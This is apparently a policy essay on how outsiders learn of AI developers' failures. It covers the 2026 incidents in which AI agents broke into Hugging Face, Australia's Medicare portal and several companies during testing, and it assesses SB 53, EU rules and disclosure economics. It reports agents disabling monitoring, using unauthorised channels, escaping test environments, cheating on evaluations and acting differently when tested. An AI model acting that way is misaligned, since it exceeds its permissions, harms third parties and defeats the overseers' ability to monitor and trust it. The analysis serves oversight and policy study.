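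A developer could truthfully have written that either model had safeguards against biological misuse, but only a test could show that one model's safeguards took more than 40 times as long to defeat. Even the stronger safeguards took only seven hours to defeat, which is not long for someone serious about building a weapon.

The institute still depends on developers in other ways. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests what companies agree to provide. It may never see a model that a company uses only internally, or it may see an early version that differs from the one released. It also did not name the two models in its report, so the public could not tell whose safeguards had failed in 10 minutes, though the British government knew.

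The AI Office has a legal power that the institute lacks. According to Mondaq, it can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but does not let it test a model or inspect a company. Ziosi calls the approach "trust but verify", though so far the California statute relies much more on trust than on verification.

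Regulators also learn from employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. It does not protect them for talking to journalists, and other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also let the staff covered by SB 53 raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on how it is responding.

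The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Public reporting matters most when an AI agent attacks someone else's network, because the victim may notice before the developer does. But the California office is required to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public.

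### From questions to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further than any official in Brussels. He announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other incidents. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with SEC and US Census Bureau websites.

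Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News, he claims that the company created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and broke California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident", so he could sue even though SB 53 apparently did not cover it. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

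Much of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. He cited its report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding, in a research paper, that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also used OpenAI's earlier public assurances that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. He alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

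He also drew a conclusion from OpenAI's silence. His office said that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and that nobody knows the full extent because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI must know a good deal about its own incidents, so the theory of disclosure supports some suspicion. But a company that expects a lawsuit has another reason to say little, because its answers could be used against it. OpenAI's silence in November is therefore weaker evidence than the same silence would have been in July.

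Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the other 79 were, because an agent that opens a web page it should not have and one that steals passwords might both count.

OpenAI replied that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. It also said the lawsuit singles it out for a difficulty that every major AI developer has found. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. But Bonta's main allegation, that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough protection, could be true whether or not other companies did the same.

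A separate accusation does concern SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law with its latest model releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so. Outsiders could make this accusation because they could see both what OpenAI had promised and what it had published. They could not accuse a developer of filing an incident report late, because they have no way to know that one was due.

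Only the attorney general can enforce California's SB 53, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes at its reported annualised revenue of $50 billion. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would be $1.5 billion at the same revenue. The California penalty is unlikely to change a large developer's plans by itself, although a finding that the company had misled the public could cost it more in other lawsuits.

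California may soon ask for more from developers. Two days after the lawsuit, the state recommended legislation that would include safety standards and continuing oversight, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### Do confidential reports help the public?

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law. Journalists and investors therefore cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI reported its agents' interference with monitoring. Critics can fairly object that this leaves the public uninformed and also hides how well the regulator is doing, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials read a serious report and did nothing.

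The yearly summary will help only a little. It has to be anonymous, but so few companies train frontier models that the details of an incident can easily identify one. An account of 700 agents breaking into a software platform would point to OpenAI even without the name. The Office of Emergency Services will have to leave out most of the informative details or accept that readers will guess which company was involved.

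Defenders of confidentiality reply that developers will tell a regulator more if nobody publishes the report. The California lawsuit gives this some support, since OpenAI's published findings about its own agents became part of the case against it. Lawmakers justified the exemption differently, writing that the reports could contain information that might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. As with test results, this is a better reason to withhold the technical details than to withhold the fact that an attack happened.

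Developers also may not be very candid in confidential reports if the regulator can punish them for what they disclose. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use those reports to penalise the pilots. SB 53 keeps developers' reports from the public but does not prevent the attorney general from using them in court. A developer's lawyers are therefore likely to review a confidential incident report almost as carefully as a public one.

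Europe's experience so far is not encouraging for supporters of either confidential or public reporting. The AI Office receives confidential reports, but Virkkunen found them too patchy to show how many incidents had occurred. Publishing them would not have filled the gaps, though it would have let victims and journalists point out what was missing. The Office does share some of what it learns in general terms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which has business and civil society members, an overview of recent developments in AI, including incidents.

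## Why failures surprise outsiders

Bad news about an AI developer can reach outsiders late because the developer did not notice the problem, because it noticed and kept quiet, or because it published the facts and outsiders did not take them in. Missed problems call for better monitoring, hidden ones for reporting rules, and overlooked disclosures for more careful reading by outsiders. Better monitoring is a poor substitute for reporting rules, and vice versa.

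In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' systems without permission while the companies were testing them or using them internally. These incidents mainly concern third-party risk.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First public statement | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Late September, by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | OpenAI did not notice for up to 54 days, then took at least 29 more to tell the government |
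| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July, though staff saw warning signs from late May | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July | OpenAI did not connect the signs |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Anthropic did not notice for up to nearly four months |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | Late July at the latest | The Wall Street Journal, then Google on 18 September | Google probably did not notice for about two months, then kept quiet for seven weeks |
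| Meta model enters one company's systems | Not stated | Probably late July | 5 August, by Meta | Meta probably did not notice |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email, but it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing documents released to parliament, puts the breach early on 19 June and the email early on 10 September, Australian time. The gap was therefore 83 days using either country's dates.

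### Problems that the developer had missed

Most of the delay in the table is time when the developer didn't know about the incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had found all three of its cases by 24 July. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

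Anthropic had nothing to disclose before late July, but it could have found out sooner. The search took about a day. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the test logs as they came in, would have helped.

OpenAI had some warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was communicating through an unauthorised channel and that agents had reached the internet when they should not have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The leaders who dealt with a further incident on 5 July did not know about the channel or see why it mattered.

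OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI asked outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so its own report is the main evidence for what happened in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A company can have information that its spokespeople do not. If a journalist had asked OpenAI in early July whether its agents stayed inside their test environments, a spokesperson might honestly have said yes. In Dye's theory, the meaning of a developer's silence depends on how likely the developer is to have the information. In a large company, that depends partly on whether warnings reach the right people.

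Hugging Face, the victim, first told the public about the break-in on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had worked out that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### News that the developer kept back

Google is the clearest case of a developer that knew about failures and did not announce them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal had published them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. It had also contacted the three hacked companies.

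The claim about the checks is weak, because the model stopped only after it had entered the systems. Even so, Google had a more favourable incident to report than Anthropic, whose Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. If Google had expected outsiders to treat silence as bad news, it would have gained by publishing this in early August, when readers could compare it with Anthropic's account. It may instead have assumed that publishing would bring a mildly bad headline and silence would bring none.

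OpenAI also did not disclose the Medicare breach for at least 29 days. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Within three days of finding its own cases, Anthropic had notified the victims it could reach, and it published within six. OpenAI had more to check, since its review covered billions of runs and Anthropic's covered 141,006. But it could have told Australia about the Medicare breach before finishing its review.

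The Australian government was partly responsible for how long the public had to wait after 10 September. An official at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models but left out the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission.

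Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned about its case from Irregular, so Meta had probably known about it for little more than a week when it became public. Meta may not have chosen that date freely, since Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on unnamed sources.

### What a careful reader could have expected

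OpenAI's email to Australia went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which also received hoaxes and was checked once a day. The agency took five days to confirm the weakness and nine to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay by contacting a senior official directly.

Outsiders can also read a document and miss what it implies. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was useful for interpreting the model's test scores, but readers could also have taken it as a warning that the model might break other limits to get a better score, which is roughly what happened at Hugging Face.

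In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) cited research by the UK AI Security Institute showing that models such as Sol could increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations. A careful reader of both findings could have expected this kind of incident, though not its date or victim. But an internal research model did most of the damage, rather than Sol. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so outsiders had no system card to judge it by.

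The Medicare breach was partly foreseeable by the end of July. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it was finding a small number of cases in which its models had got into accounts on other services, but that it had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face incident. A reader could infer that more cases would follow, but not that one of them involved a government.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted its three cases from its published documents, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection. But after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, readers had good reason to ask every developer that ran similar tests whether it had checked them. Meta's case became public only six days after Anthropic's, so outsiders had little time to anticipate it.

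Google's case was much easier to predict. By early August, Irregular had said that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all the same problem, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients.

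Irregular might have refused even if no other client was affected, to protect its clients' confidentiality, so its refusal was only moderately strong evidence that one was. Suppose a reader initially put the chance of another affected client at 50%. If Irregular was certain to refuse when there was one and had a 50% chance of refusing when there wasn't, its refusal should have raised the reader's estimate to 67%. Google confirmed its cases six weeks later.

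### How hidden bad news builds up

Finance researchers have studied how shareholders' risk changes when managers repeatedly withhold bad news. Suppose good and bad news are equally common and each item changes a company's value by 2%. A manager who publishes good news at once but holds bad news until there are five items gives investors a series of 2% rises followed by a single fall of about 10%. The manager can do this only if quiet periods are common enough that investors don't read each one as bad news.

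*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) looks for signs that managers delay bad news. If they let good news leak out early and hold bad news back, official announcements of bad news should surprise investors more than announcements of good news. The paper examines dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and finds that share prices reacted more strongly to bad announcements than to good ones. This supports the idea of delay but doesn't prove it, because the bad news may just have been more serious.

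In *R² Around the World*, Jin and Myers (2006) explained why managers eventually stop hiding bad news. In their model, managers take part of the company's cash for themselves. When business is worse than investors believe, managers can hide this for a while by taking less. If the losses continue, hiding them becomes too expensive, and all the hidden news comes out at once. Using data from 40 stock markets between 1990 and 2001, Jin and Myers found that share price crashes were more common in countries where companies were less transparent.

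Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2009) tested the idea on individual American companies in *Opaque Financial Reports, R², and Crash Risk*. They measured opacity by adding up the size of each company's discretionary accruals over three years. Accruals are the part of reported profit that the company has not received in cash. Some follow from sales and equipment, and the rest are discretionary, which gives managers room to adjust profits. The study defined a crash as a week in which a company's return, after allowing for market and industry movements, was more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average.

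If returns followed a normal distribution, about 5% of companies would have at least one such week in a year, but in the study about 17% did. That difference alone is weak evidence of hidden news, because share prices often move sharply for other reasons. More relevantly, the share prices of companies with more opaque accounts were more likely to crash. This link seems to have faded after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting, which suggests that companies could no longer hide as much.

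These measures are of little use for Anthropic or OpenAI so far, because they require about a year of weekly stock returns and three years of accounts. Unusual accruals would also be a poor indicator of whether a developer was hiding a misbehaving agent.

The explanation may apply to developers without a trading history. A developer that has kept quiet about one incident will find the next harder to disclose, because people will ask what else it has hidden. An outside event, such as a victim's announcement, can then force it to disclose several at once. Hindustan Times reports that Reuters counted more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents disclosed in two months, which looks like a company releasing bad news it had held back.

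But a company that had just started looking for incidents would produce the same burst. To tell the two apart, outsiders need to know when the developer discovered each incident. Incidents that had been held back would have discovery dates spread over many months, while a new search would find most incidents shortly before publication. The Medicare dates fit a search followed by a delay. The discovery date in that case is public largely because an Australian senator asked for the documents.

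### What a clean record can show

Even an honest developer with good monitoring can go a long time without a rare failure. Suppose that each test run has the same chance p of a serious failure and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this to 5%:

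(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

Under the rule of three, a system with 300 clean runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, though the true rate may be far lower.

Rare failures can take many runs to find. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Someone who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 96% chance of finding none. At the same failure rate, a tester would need about 70,000 new runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one intrusion. The true number could be higher, because four of the six intrusions came from the same exercise and were probably not independent.

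The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If a developer's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, a record with no detected failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30/n instead of 3/n. From April until late July, Anthropic appeared to have a clean record in these tests because it had not yet looked at the relevant runs.

Years provide much less evidence than test runs because there are so few of them. By the end of November 2026, four years had passed since the release of ChatGPT. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe had been constant, four years without one would be compatible with a risk of up to 53% a year. (This figure uses the exact equation because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few years.) Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they need reasons other than the clean record. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, since an agent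 that can work alone for days can do things that the first ChatGPT could not.

### Four developers and one contractor

Combining the records of several developers can help observers learn faster only if the developers fail for separate reasons, and in 2026 several of them did not. Tests run by one company, Irregular, led to incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for test environments that were not properly isolated from the internet. OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own test environment had failed.

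Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of an incident in any year. The table shows why a shared cause matters by comparing four unrelated causes with a single contractor whose mistake affects all four developers.

| | Unrelated causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers with an incident each year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a year with no incidents | 66% | 90% |
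| Chance that all four have an incident in the same year | 0.01% | 10% |

A shared cause of failure leaves the average number of failures the same, but it produces more years without failures and makes the bad years much worse. Outsiders are therefore more likely to feel safe just before several developers fail together. An investor who owns shares in all four developers gets little protection from diversifying.

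A shared cause also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If four developers each go five years without an incident and their risks are unrelated, outsiders have 20 years of evidence and can put an upper limit of about 14% on each developer's yearly risk. If all four depend on the same contractor, outsiders have only five years of evidence, and the limit rises to about 45%.

Developers rarely publish a full list of their contractors, so outsiders may not know which failures could be linked. Other shared dependencies, such as a cloud provider, widely used software or a common training method, could also link failures.

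Like the failures, the discoveries were linked. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers. Constantin points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) that the public then learned about the cases in stages, with Google's case last. Someone following the news could easily have thought that agents had suddenly become more dangerous in late July, although some of the incidents dated from April and May.

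Lahav said that Irregular fixed the problem within a day. The fix removes one cause, but some models still tend to go beyond their task when they can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

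### Overreaction after a vivid incident

Observers who underestimate a risk while nothing happens may overestimate it after an incident. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that purchases of flood insurance in the United States rose sharply in the year after a flood, then steadily fell back to their old level. Purchases also rose, by a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as one that had.

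The extra purchases may have been reasonable, because people can learn from a flood about a danger they had ignored. In that case, the mistake would be to forget it later. Increased concern about AI agents after July 2026 could also have been a sensible correction, so the increase alone is not evidence of overreaction.

Counting linked incidents separately is a clearer error. An observer might expect one serious testing failure across the industry every ten years, and give that belief as much weight as ten years of evidence. A simple update adds the new year and its failures to those ten years. One failure in the new year raises the estimate from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18% a year. Treating the four developers' announcements about Irregular as four unrelated failures raises it to 5/11, or 45%. Someone relying mostly on headlines could easily have made this mistake, because each company's disclosure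 was a separate story.

Observers can also treat an incident as evidence of the wrong risk. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. If so, the incidents are strong evidence about the danger of testing models without safeguards, but weaker evidence about the danger from ordinary customer use. Globes reports that experts quoted by CNBC thought the coverage was a bit too dramatic, because the models had been instructed to look for weaknesses. The experts also criticised the developers and their contractor, saying that monitoring could have caught the problem in time.

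Investors reacted most sharply that autumn to Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, as traders feared that a slowdown would reduce spending on chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and Sam Altman said their companies would not cut investment, which suggests that the first reaction was too strong, although enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped. The fall reflected fears about growth, so it is weak evidence of how investors judged the harm to Hugging Face or anyone else.

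Staff at Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, while Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Both views were defensible. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent had entered a government system without permission, and the company took 83 days to notify the government. An outsider who relied on the minister's words would have overestimated the damage, but relying on the staff's rating could have led them to underestimate the chance of a worse incident.

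## Which disclosure rules make outside judgement better or worse

Lawmakers can decide what companies must disclose, in what form, how quickly and to whom. Researchers have little evidence yet of how these choices affect frontier AI developers, so most of what they know comes from disclosure rules for mines, restaurants, banks and companies that lost customers' data. Failures in those fields happen often enough to count, and people mostly agree on what a failure is, but neither is true of the worst risks from AI.

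### Compulsory or voluntary

Companies that can choose what to disclose tend to leave out bad news, and many readers do not allow for this. A compulsory rule removes the choice, and US mines provide some of the best evidence that it can also reduce harm to third parties. In 2010, after a disaster killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also report it within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use for urgent news.

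*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines owned by the 151 companies under this rule with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Both groups had followed similar trends since 2000 and responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to both. Labour productivity at the coal mines also fell, which cost the owners about 0.9% of revenue.

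The safety records were already on the mine regulator's website, usually within a day of an inspection. The study therefore shows what can happen when companies have to report public information to investors, not when they have to reveal secrets. Share prices fell by 0.41% on average after a company reported an imminent danger on Form 8-K. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after these reports as when the danger appeared only on the website. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' compulsory safety disclosures. The evidence that the mines became safer is stronger than the evidence about why.

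A similar rule for publicly traded AI developers could draw investors' attention to incidents that are already public, but it might not reduce harm as much. Government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and record violations of the same regulations. No inspector does this for AI developers, so a developer would have to find and classify its own failures before it could disclose them.

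Compulsory disclosure also makes silence easier to interpret. *Incomplete Disclosure* examined restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grades. It proposes that some of the best A-grade restaurants did not display theirs because they felt no need to prove themselves, while weaker As and better Bs displayed theirs to stand out. A developer with an excellent reputation might publish little for the same reason, and outsiders who assumed the worst would misjudge it.

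### Standard or free format

A developer that designs its own report can choose the tests and conditions that suit it. A standard format makes omissions easier to see and results easier to compare. Los Angeles County adopted a very simple standard format in January 1998, when it began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. An A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. In some cities restaurants could choose whether to display the card, and hygiene there improved almost as much as where display was compulsory. This suggests that a standard format may be enough to make unraveling work,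 meaning that firms disclose voluntarily because people would take silence as a bad sign. However, the restaurants may have acted early because they expected display to become compulsory.

The study's most famous result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness, is now in doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. They also applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent benefit. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their comparison with the rest of California but acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. Neither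 side challenged the findings on scores and revenue.

Researchers had thousands of inspections and a monthly count of hospital patients, and they still disagreed about whether the grades made anyone healthier. A rule meant to prevent rare AI catastrophes would be far harder to evaluate.

Grades can also be unreliable. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho found that restaurant grades were inflated in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. AI testers agree even less about how to measure, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A standard list of facts about how the developer ran each test would expose that disagreement, which a single compulsory grade would hide.

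The prominence of a disclosure also affects how people respond to it. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to post San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores. Posting the scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%. A worrying result on page 180 of a system card could have more effect if the developer had to put it on the first page.

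### Numbers or prose

Companies can easily copy general warnings from one another. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that after the SEC's 2011 guidance, whether a company mentioned cyber risk no longer predicted later incidents. The length of the warnings was still related to later incidents, so readers could learn something from how much a company wrote even when nearly every company included a warning.

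The SEC had tried to prevent this. According to Mondaq's *SEC issues guidance on cybersecurity disclosure obligations*, the guidance told companies to tailor their warnings and avoid "boilerplate". But the fear of lawsuits still encouraged companies to list every risk. The same incentive applies to AI, so a rule that required developers only to discuss their safety risks would probably produce more general text.

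Numbers are harder to copy, and investors or regulators may later be able to check them. Their main weakness is that companies can improve a number without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 100 and detects 20%. The first reports 36 and the second reports 20, so the developer with more incidents and weaker detection looks safer. To interpret the counts, readers would need to know how many runs each company reviewed and how it searched them. Anthropic gave the number of runs for its July review.

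Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that graded health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal. The danger is greater for AI because a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, and the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Changing the test regularly would make gaming harder, but it would also make it harder to compare scores from year to year.

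### Prompt or periodic

A deadline limits how long a company can hold back bad news, but it may also make the company publish before it understands what happened. Every US state now requires companies to notify people of certain breaches of their personal data. States adopted these laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare companies that were already covered with companies that were not.

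Studies disagree about whether data breach notification laws raise or lower risk for shareholders. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that share price crashes became more likely after a state passed such a law. They suggest that managers held back other bad news because they feared investors would overreact to it on top of a compulsory breach announcement. According to Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, a study of 3,615 companies by Cao, Phan and Silveri also found a higher risk of crashes. But Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws reduced shareholder risk by encouraging managers to improve security.

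A company might both protect its data better and become more secretive about other problems. Researchers also disagree about whether notification laws reduce breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, while other work has found no change. The evidence is too mixed to show that a notification law for AI incidents would prevent them, but it suggests that a law covering only one type of bad news may affect what companies disclose about everything else.

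Hilary's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Insider Trading* also reports that after data breach disclosure laws took effect, company insiders sold shares faster and more profitably, and the companies' disclosures became more ambiguous. These side effects were weaker where the laws were stricter, so the remedy may be a stricter law rather than no law.

Companies with some choice over when they disclose can also pick a date that suits them. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz studied US announcements from 2008 to 2018 and found that companies tended to announce breaches when the business press was busy with other news. This cut the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million, according to *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022). Another tactic is to publish good news on the same day.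 *Strategic news bundling and privacy breach disclosures* found that share prices fell by 0.27% on average after a breach became public, but each additional favourable report from the company could raise the return by 0.47%.

Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. That leaves them little time to wait for a busy news day. Ostertág and Stanek examined 48 of these filings and found that share prices had fallen by an average of 3.1% after five days and 2.7% after 20 days. Individual results varied so much that the 20-day fall could easily be due to chance.

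A company's first report of an incident is often incomplete. Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, reported an incident in May 2024 and amended its filing in June and August. AI incidents may take longer to understand, since a developer might have to search billions of runs to learn whether an agent had done the same thing elsewhere. A short early report with required updates would therefore suit AI incidents better than a single full report. Readers should not treat the first version as the developer's final account.

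### Public or confidential

Bank supervisors have argued for years about whether publishing stress test results can do harm. The US Federal Reserve uses these tests to calculate how much money each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Its 2013 test assumed that unemployment would reach 12% and share prices would fall by more than half. The Fed published the results for each of the 18 banks it tested.

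*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) concludes that disclosure is beneficial overall, because investors can avoid risky banks or charge them more, and the public can judge whether supervisors are doing their job. The paper also describes four ways disclosure could do harm, which apply to AI developers to different degrees.

| Possible harm from publishing bank results | Does it apply to AI developers? |
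|---|---|
| Banks that share risks by lending to one another may stop once they know which are weak | Hardly, since developers do not insure one another in this way |
| Managers may make short-sighted decisions in order to pass | Strongly, since a developer can train a model for a known test |
| Lenders may rush to withdraw money because they expect others to do so | Less, since customers rarely lose money by leaving last, though a developer that needs new funding could suffer |
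| Traders may gather less information of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices | Less, since share prices reveal little about third-party risk anyway |

Goldstein and Sapra recommend that the Fed keep its test models secret so that banks don't "study to the test", according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*. They also want the Fed to publish each bank's risks in detail, so that investors can see whether a bank cheated. An AI regulator could similarly keep the test questions secret and publish the results and test conditions.

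Withholding results also has drawbacks. When the Fed planned to withhold individual banks' results from a 2020 test of the effects of Covid-19, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the test's credibility. The case for secrecy is stronger for routine inspections, where *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that publication could make it harder for a supervisor to collect information. An AI regulator could similarly publish standard test results and keep its day-to-day correspondence with developers confidential.

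### Protection from liability

Developers may admit more if their admissions cannot be used against them in court. The theoretical paper *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) finds that regulators who want banks to tell the truth have to treat them leniently. Lenders expect this leniency and charge the banks more because of it. If the same argument holds for AI, a regulator might have to overlook some faults to learn about others, leaving people less protected from the faults it overlooks.

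Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. Suppose a developer suspects that one of its agents has broken into another company's network. If it investigates and discloses the break-in, lost business and lawsuits will cost it $50 million. If it does not investigate, there is a 20% chance that the victim will discover the break-in and announce it, which would cost the developer $150 million. The expected cost of not investigating is $30 million, so the developer has a financial reason not to investigate.

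Looking for a break-in would be worthwhile for the developer if legal protection halved the cost of disclosing it to $25 million, or if a penalty raised the cost of being found out above $250 million. Protection is cheaper for the developer but could leave victims without compensation. A law could avoid this by letting victims sue over the break-in but barring them from using the developer's own report as evidence, similar to the protection for American pilots' reports.

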